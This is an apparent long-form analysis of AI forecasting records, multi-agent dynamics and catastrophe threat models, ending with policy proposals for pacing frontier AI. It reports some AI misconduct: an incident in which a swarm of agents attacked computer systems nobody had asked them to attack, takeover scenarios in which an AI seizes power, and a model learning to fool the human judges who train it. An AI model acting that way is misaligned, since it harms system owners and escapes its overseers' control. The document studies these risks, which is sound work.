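The reassuring result assumes that developers can train on everything they have kept, and keeping old data doesn't provide human text about later events. Still, the loop was real and turned out to be manageable, because its effect depended on a choice that developers could change. To show that another loop in AI will run out of control, one has to show both that it exists and that the people inside it can't or won't change what they do.

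### Populations of agents

The closest match to Holland's definition is a population of AI agents that respond to one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of one language model play a naming game. In each round the program paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see their last five games, but nobody told them they belonged to a group.

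With most of the models, the whole population had settled on a single letter after about 15 rounds, and populations of 200 did so nearly as fast. A simple mathematical model of naming games, devised long before, predicted the shape of this process well. Predicting which letter would win was harder. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent with no memory chose them about equally often, yet the groups favoured one.

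Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to how agents react to failure. They showed one model a made-up history in which it had played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times. It chose M next 85% of the time. An unbiased model would have chosen Q as often when the letters were swapped, but this one did so only 45% of the time. This difference tilted agents' choices towards M by their third game, and later games reinforced the tilt.

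Tests on individual agents can sometimes reveal how a group will behave, but the tester needs to know what situations the group will create. Ashery and colleagues conclude that group bias isn't easy to deduce from isolated agents. That holds for the obvious test of asking an agent for a letter, but they found the cause of the bias by questioning a single model about histories it might encounter.

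The researchers also added agents that always played a rival letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. Among the language models it ranged from 2%, which was one agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Populations of Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 behaved differently, so results from one version may be a poor guide to its successor.

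Hammond and colleagues describe a similar spread in an experiment where agents played a cooperation game over many generations and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, GPT-4 started near 70% and declined, and Gemini often fell below 60%. Theory suggests that worse instability is possible. Some simple learning methods that always find the best strategy when one agent uses them can cycle without settling when several do, and chaos becomes common in many mathematical models as the number of learners grows. But Hammond and colleagues know of no case of chaos among today's most advanced AI systems, and most of the research concerns small, abstract games.

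The main objection to evidence of this kind is that real agents don't pick letters for points, all run on one model, or meet at random. Ashery and colleagues list most of these limitations. The experiments leave out some sources of trouble, such as money and hostile users, and also some sources of stability, such as people who notice a problem and switch the agents off.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a less artificial setting. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed about 4 million posts and 20 million comments by some 185,000 active agents over eight months. The agents behaved much like people online. A few posts drew most of the attention, and in every month's sample the rate of new comments on a post fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age. But upvotes rose less with comments than they do on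 Reddit, where a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it gets about six times as many.

Moltbook's size was much harder to predict than these patterns. It grew very rapidly for a few weeks, peaked at about 124,000 active agents a week, and then lost more than nine-tenths of them. Extending the early trend would have given a forecast that was far too high, whereas statistics from human forums would have predicted the patterns quite well.

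Agents may not have done much of this on their own. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation that found about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. *MoltNet* (2026) summarises another study that traced many of the viral episodes to humans. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the question of whether the posting was social at all or "largely an as-if performance". Most discussions were only about three replies deep. The site is therefore good evidence of what agents do when people release them onto a forum, but it shows little about what they would do with jobs, budgets and conflicting goals.

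Even simple programs interfere with each other outside laboratories. In the World Economic Forum's *Forget about 'killer robots'*, one of the researchers who studied Wikipedia's editing bots describes pairs that undid each other's edits for years without anyone noticing, even though each bot was meant to improve the encyclopaedia. Bots worked together much better on the German Wikipedia than on the Portuguese one, although the rules and technology were nearly the same. The researcher attributes the difference to the people who ran the bots.

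### Many small harms together

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also proposes an accumulative hypothesis. In this account, smaller disruptions such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic upheaval weaken society's ability to recover over a long period, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The paper compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

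Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar idea into three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

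The first claim is the easiest to accept, but the argument depends mostly on the second, which Bales supports by describing how some harms could weaken a society's capacity to deal with others. Rising inequality may set people against their government. Repeated emergencies may use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people may be able to pay to avoid the damage and so feel little need to repair it. Disinformation may prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong.

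In terms of cascades, Bales describes an R that rises as harm accumulates. If R were 0.5 while institutions were healthy, each harm would cause half a further harm on average, and the total would be twice the original harm. If exhausted institutions let R reach 0.8, the total would be five times the original. An estimate of R from quiet years would then be too low when it mattered most. Filimonov and Sornette's R for the stock market did rise from 0.72 to 0.95 in one afternoon.

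Interaction could also reduce harm. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms, but deliberately leaves such cases out to study how things could go badly. This is a reasonable way to look for dangers, as when NASA engineers list the ways a mission could fail, but it can't show that the dangerous interactions outweigh the helpful ones. Bales claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve attention, and calls the last step, from severe harm to existential catastrophe, speculative.

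Bales thinks that step could happen in three ways. A few people or states might gain extreme power and keep it. Companies and governments might hand one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors had done so, until nobody could take control back. Or an AI system might seize power from a divided and exhausted society, even though it would have failed against a healthy one. If the last of these is right, a forecast of the risk from a single powerful AI system has to consider the condition of the society around it as well as the system's abilities.

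The slow erosion in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis should be easier to observe than a sudden takeover, since someone can count spare hospital beds or ask people how much they trust the news. But the final shock could be almost anything, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the threshold for collapse lies. A forecaster might therefore be able to tell that a society was becoming more fragile but not how close it was to collapse.

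## How past forecasts of AI have fared

Many forecasts of AI have now reached their target dates and can be checked against what happened. Forecasters have predicted test scores a year ahead fairly well, but revenue badly. When forecasting several years ahead, they have given very low odds to things that then happened.

### Test scores and revenue one year ahead

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI compared the median answers of the 421 people who replied with the results. Five questions were about benchmarks:

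| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

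RE-Bench is scored so that the code a model starts with gets 0 and a human expert gets 1. On the other four tests, the median forecasts were off by 1 to 20 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 26 to 48.

The forecasters had some help because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-Bench Verified score to about 72%. A forecast that the SWE-Bench score would stay at 72% would have missed the result by 9 points, only slightly worse than the median forecast, which missed by 7.

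The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Judging by the reasons a few dozen people gave, some thought the test was hard and didn't look at the trend. Others expected companies not to publicize high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions attracts scrutiny.

Revenue was much harder to predict. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times twelve) was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. But correcting it to about $6.4 billion and tripling it, the fastest growth many respondents had in mind, still gives only $19 billion. Revenue had grown 4.8-fold in a year.

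By contrast, forecasters overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow. About 0.45% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in 2024. The median forecast for 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

The survey also asked about danger. OpenAI rates its own models as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk, and the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The Brier score of these probabilities is

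(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% to everything. Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster, and the ratings depend partly on what OpenAI chooses to announce. Still, the miss on weapons is worth noticing. Many respondents didn't expect models to give real help to people with only basic training in biology or chemistry, and by the end of 2025 GPT-5.2 seems to have reached that level.

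### Who did the forecasting

AI Digest found its forecasters mostly through social media and its own newsletter, and they were an unusual group. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction. Even so, their benchmark forecasts were about right, and their revenue forecasts were far too low.

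A standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, did worse than AI Digest's enthusiasts. Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most of the panel expected a lower score, yet the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel therefore expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than AI Digest's enthusiasts had correctly predicted for the end of 2025. Todd also predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 23% at the end of 2026. This was again well above the panel's average, but the best score was already 53% a year earlier.

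In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, and the second group did very slightly better. Two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree completely about how much the scores matter for real work, so accuracy over one year doesn't show which of them is right about the longer run.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

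METR's time horizon allows a cleaner comparison between forecasters and trend lines because it has a published doubling time. When Cotra made a forecast in January 2026, the best model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the best horizon would reach about 18 hours by the end of the year. At the faster rate of one every four months, which METR's data had suggested since 2024, it would reach about 47 hours.

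Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours lay between the extrapolations of the slower long-run trend and the faster recent one, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. She had started from the slower trend and raised it a little because she wasn't sure the faster one would last. In March she withdrew the forecast as too low. The long-run trend therefore did worse than her forecast, and the recent trend looks much better than either.

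The Institute's panel made nearly the same mistake in the spring, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The question was about the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time, and the best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Eight and a bit months at one doubling every seven months gives

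1.5 × 2<sup>8.4/7</sup> ≈ 3.4 hours

so the panel's answer was almost exactly the old trend. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Todd had predicted 6 hours, which is about what a four-month doubling time implies, and in October thought that this was on track.

Superforecasters may also have underestimated their own skill. In February 2026 the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of accuracy in predicting world events, by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of the superforecasters thought the milestone would mean little. The human scores date from 2024, and many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data,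 where AI has an advantage.

These complaints are reasonable, but AI has since improved quickly. In July the Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The 2028 forecast could still be right, because matching the forecasters is not the same as beating them, but it no longer looks likely.

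### Three years ahead

In 2022 the Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Thirty-eight of its 172 questions have now come due, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
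|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where 1 is the worst possible. A single event can't show that a probability of 2.3% was wrong, but the superforecasters assigned an average probability of under 10% to the four outcomes that occurred. The experts assigned about 25%, which is better but still low.

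The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram or less in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be removing at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So general pessimism about technology can't explain their low forecasts for AI.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The comparison somewhat favors the rules, because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. The no-change rule would have been very inaccurate on the AI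 benchmarks.

### Decades ahead

The best-known long-range forecast of AI is Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, usually called Bio Anchors. It estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that matched people, using several guesses based on biology, such as the number of calculations done by all animal brains over the whole of evolution. It then estimated how fast the available compute was growing, counting better algorithms as extra compute, to find when there would be enough. The median estimate was about 2050.

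That date is still in the future, so the forecast can't be scored yet, but its assumptions have had more than five years to be tested. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares them with later data gathered by Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how fast compute would get cheaper and on how much companies would spend, even though few people in 2020 expected them to spend such sums on data centres. But she assumed that better algorithms would make compute about 30% more effective each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Overall, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she forecast.

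To see what this does to a date, take a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance the model had to cover. At 3.6-fold a year, crossing it takes

ln 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ ln 3.6 ≈ 22 years

and at 10.7-fold it takes about 12. John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, which had given a median of 2043. The corrected version gave 2030.

Cotra had based the figure for algorithms mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match an early image-recognition network halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. The report then lowered the figure, on the grounds that progress towards a much harder goal would probably be slower. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks, since easy tasks have fewer improvements left to find. Using the study's figure unchanged would have closed only about a third of the gap, measured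 in logarithms. The rest came from relying on an easy task.

Cotra wrote at the time that this part of the model had received the least attention. In an early critique, the blogger nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers that were mostly guesses, and this criticism has held up well. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for these numbers where a range was needed, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

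Some cruder forecasts look better. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s by estimating the computing power of the brain. Hans Moravec used roughly the same method in 1988 and predicted 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. The thirty-year spread among these predictions is a fair measure of the method's precision.

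Expert forecasts today are spread just as widely. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work before 2100. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

### A scenario and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and others, a detailed story in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It includes many numbers that readers can check. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began.

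In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Averaging over categories of prediction, it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but the team preferred the first method because nearly half of the individual predictions were about compute.

The accuracy of the predictions for 2025 in AI 2027 varied widely. The predicted best score on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of the year was 85%, and the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The time horizon grew either on schedule or at two-thirds of the predicted pace, depending on which predicted curve one uses. There are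 two curves because the graph that the team first published contained an error.

The story also got some large things wrong. It gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the team now thinks the gap among American companies is two months at most. By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that one of the story's main events for mid-2026, a Chinese government drive to merge the country's AI projects, had not happened. They considered their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error.

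By then revenue was well above the story's figures. Todd notes that the story had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Critics reply that revenue and benchmarks are the wrong things to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google have grown much more slowly than the story implied.

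Meanwhile, the team revised its own dates considerably. In December 2025 it published a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Most of the change came from rethinking how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of it, and relatively little came from new evidence. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The time horizon was growing faster than they had expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the horizon needed for full automation from three years to one.

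The largest change came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now all expect an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

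An outcome with a 4% probability can still happen by chance, but the team thinks its model was wrong and has listed possible reasons. Other well-informed people were surprised too. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Forecasters ought to change their minds when they learn something, and these revisions stayed within the ranges they had stated, so the revisions don't prove that the forecasts are worthless. But the ranges can be too wide to test soon. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, and hardly anything that happens in the next few years could contradict that. Most people quote only the median, which moved by years at a time.

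### Whether anyone dated the mathematics

In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about the future of AI. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054.

In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers had expected to wait about thirty years, but it took less than two. Todd, who follows AI closely and is more optimistic than most, had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In January 2026 Cotra thought AI would probably solve the hardest problem in that year's olympiad, but probably would not write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics journal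 would publish.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many people make predictions about AI that some will be right by luck. We can learn little from one correct forecast unless we also know what the same person got wrong.

The mathematics is a useful test because forecasters had a good trend line for something very close to it. In January, Cotra worked out that a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, her median forecast for the end of 2026, implied a FrontierMath score of about 85%. The actual score had reached 94% by September. So the trend roughly predicted that models would solve nearly all of these very hard problems with known answers.

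But nobody had a trend to extrapolate for problems without known answers, because AI had not yet solved any famous ones. Forecasters had to guess how long after solving problems with known answers AI would start solving these, and most of them, like Todd, guessed that new insight would come much later. There is a similar gap between benchmark scores and many of the abilities that matter for safety, such as planning an attack that nobody has tried before.

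NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic now thinks AI able to improve itself without people is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, partly because the mathematics looked creative.

### Why most of the misses were too low

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. The first is that progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay fast. Todd often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, as Cotra did to some extent with the time horizon, but the new trend held.

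Second, low scores are misleading. On a test whose scores follow an S-shaped curve, steady progress means a steady rise in ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. Going from 2% to 4% in a year adds 0.71 to this quantity. Adding 0.71 to a score of 10% gives about 18%, but a forecaster who expects gains of two points a year will predict 12%. This error makes forecasts too low when scores are small, which is when a new benchmark is most interesting.

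Some forecasts overestimated progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes reasonable arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but the longest measured by November was still under five. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey but overestimated nearly every benchmark in it. Todd thinks leaders of AI companies have been slightly too optimistic as a group. He suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to eighteen.

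The tendency of past forecasts to be too low is also weaker evidence about future forecasts than the number of misses suggests. Scores on different benchmarks rise together, so one year of unexpectedly fast progress makes nearly every forecast too low. The four low probabilities in the 2022 tournament are therefore closer to one surprise than to four. The whole record since then may contain only two or three independent surprises, of which reasoning models are the clearest. A forecaster who responds by raising every future estimate by a large margin is betting on another surprise in the same direction. That could well be right, especially if AI is now speeding up AI research, but the past misses alone don't establish it.

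Selection also distorts the record. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of the years up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged to read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the first four. This was remarkable forecasting, but it is also one of the reasons people pay attention to Kokotajlo, and few people remember the 2021 scenarios that went wrong. Surveys that score everyone on the same questions avoid this problem. In the AI Digest survey, Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, and his colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came 10th and 16th, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. These are very good results, though a reader of the 2021 scenario might have expected even better.

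### How far ahead each kind of forecast has worked

The record is short, so these judgements of the forecast range are rough:

| Target | Range the record supports | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average test scores | At least a year against "no change"; no clear gain over a recent trend line | AI Digest survey; the index forecast for 2026 |
| Spending on compute and its price | About five years | Bio Anchors |
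| Algorithmic progress | Not shown | Bio Anchors assumed 30% a year, and the figure was about 200% |
| AI companies' revenue | A year against "no change", but with errors of about twofold | AI Digest survey |
| Public concern about AI | Less than a year | "No change" beat the median forecast |
| A particular new skill | Less than three years, and perhaps less than one | Olympiad gold; open problems in mathematics |
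| The year in which AI does its own research | Unknown | Nobody can score it yet, and medians moved by years during 2026 |

Bio Anchors would have forecast algorithmic progress better if it had simply used the published rate, though both were far too low. The range for a new skill is the most doubtful entry because it rests on a handful of events, which people chose to ask about partly because they seemed far away. For test scores, a forecaster would probably do well to extend the most recent trend without adjusting it towards the older one. That would have worked in 2025 and 2026, but it would fail in the first year after a slowdown.

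Past forecasts give almost no help in judging the risk of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the questions that have come due and their estimates of extinction risk by 2100 were all close to zero. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such probabilities, unlike most numerical forecasts that governments use, don't come from any validated method. Forecasters who put the risk high could answer that the low probabilities people with excellent records gave in 2022 to AI winning olympiad gold didn't come from a validated method either. The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030.

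## What to do if the course of AI cannot be foreseen

Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that an AI disaster was not inevitable but was plausible, because AI is unpredictable. Others also consider AI unpredictable but conclude that governments should not make expensive plans against dangers they can't forecast. Which conclusion is right depends on how quickly the harm grows when things turn out worse than expected.

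### When uncertainty makes the danger worse

Suppose a country needs five years to protect its power grid against AI-assisted attacks, and the best guess is that AI will be able to carry out such attacks in eight years. If the guess is right, the country will be ready in time. But if the ability is equally likely to arrive in four years or in twelve, there is an even chance that the country won't be ready, even though the average is still eight. Having four more years than expected in one case doesn't make up for being a year late in the other.

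Uncertainty about how readily failures spread also raises the expected size of a cascade. Suppose each failure causes an average of R further failures. If R is 0.5, the expected total is 2 failures, including the first. If R is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, its average is still 0.5, but the expected total is (1.1 + 10)/2, or about 5.6. Uncertainty has the same effect whenever harm grows faster and faster as conditions get worse.

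Uncertainty doesn't always increase the expected harm. If harm rises in proportion to how badly things go, good and bad surprises cancel out. Uncertainty also does no harm if even the bad surprise is manageable, as when the attacks might become possible in six years or ten. And it lowers the expected harm if the best guess is already a disaster. If the attacks are expected to become possible in four years and that guess is right, the country will be too late, but if they are equally likely to become possible in one year or seven, it has an even chance of being ready in time. So people who think, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that disaster from superhuman AI is easy to predict should be relieved by any good reason to doubt the prediction.

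Benefits can be lopsided too, since curing a major disease ten years early saves a great many lives. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for caution only if the bad surprises would be larger than the good ones or harder to undo.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Kolt and colleagues think many AI risks are of the lopsided kind. They propose that governments keep revising their rules, act on less evidence than regulators usually demand, and be able to intervene early and on a large scale.

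Kolt and colleagues' main analogy is an epidemic. Closing a border works best when there are few cases, which is also when a government knows least about the disease. If cases double every three days, a government that waits fifteen days for better data will face 32 times as many. They say that the harms of delay often multiply, while the harms of acting early often just add up. The case for a strong measure can therefore get weaker as the evidence improves, because closing a border does little good once the disease is everywhere.

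Kolt and colleagues imagine a flaw in a widely used AI tool for automated share trading. A regulator might have to step in before anyone has lost much money, and reach every firm that uses the tool. People can't check that many systems by hand, so Kolt and colleagues think regulators may have to let AI systems do some of the checking, despite the risks. They would also let a regulator tighten safety standards after interim results from testers who attack a model to find dangerous abilities.

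Kolt and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. They think this largely ignores harms that spread unpredictably from one system to another. A company could list every harm it could reasonably foresee and still leave out the most important one. Their worry is fair, but the wording may be better than they suggest. An insurer can foresee that some houses will burn down without knowing which, and regulators could likewise read "foreseeable" as covering kinds of accident, not only particular ones.

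A rule made early may regulate the wrong thing. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Had it stayed in force with the same threshold, it would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, which according to Kaplan were trained with less compute. People in 2023 had good reason to think that the most dangerous models would be the ones that used the most compute, but they did not foresee how much developers would gain from better methods.

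Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that premature rules can be badly designed and obstruct progress, but thinks that waiting for mature research could take decades. He recommends releasing rough safety rules early and revising them often, as AI companies do with their products. He has in mind if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. He suggests that critics should worry less about how rigorous these documents are and more about how often companies revise them.

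An if-then commitment does not require anyone to forecast when a model will gain a given ability, which is a great advantage because forecasters have done badly at predicting when particular skills will arrive. But somebody has to notice when a model has the ability, and that can be hard even with inside access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

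Anthropic has proposed a law whose criteria the government would review at least once a year, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The government would eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on abilities. A power to revise rules is of little use if nobody knows when to use it. Kolt and colleagues, who prefer open-ended standards to detailed rules, note that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to change its list of high-risk uses.

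A more serious objection is that the harm from acting early may also grow over time. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, give an example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that all such software include a way for officials to read private messages. Courts and later governments reversed these policies, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, the losses would have grown every year as more of the economy moved online. Early action is therefore safest when a government can easily undo it.

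### Slowing down or not building

Some researchers who see neural networks as complex adaptive systems draw more cautious advice from the comparison. Doctors avoid low doses of antibiotics because some bacteria survive and evolve resistance. Similarly, these researchers would not train a model under careless human judges and gradually improve the judges, since the model could learn to fool each set in turn. They would also avoid positive feedback loops, especially ones that quickly increase a model's abilities. They think AI developers should learn from synthetic biology, where scientists accept that nobody should make certain things, such as engineered viruses, without strong reasons and safeguards.

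The Roots of Progress, a blog on technology and history, replies that people have made themselves much safer from infectious disease, which is also a complex system, partly because many kinds of bacteria share a few mechanisms that antibiotics can disrupt. But that progress took about 150 years, and people may not have that long to learn how to make AI safer.

The feedback loop that worries people most is AI speeding up AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave this loop as one of two reasons. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network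 of hijacked computers.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He later argued that one or two extra years of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. In his three-step plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

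A second essay, on 30 November, set out principles for a law, listed in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block a model that failed outside tests. To limit the speed of self-improvement, a company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Anthropic has already put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

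By a rough estimate from Burtsev's formula, the waiting period would slow the loop by about a third but wouldn't stop it, because waiting doesn't change how much the effects grow from one generation to the next. In the earlier example, with a new model every six months, the effects of an improvement doubled about every ten months. Adding two or three months to each generation would lengthen the doubling time to 14 or 15 months. Companies would try to recover some of the lost time by doing other work during the wait.

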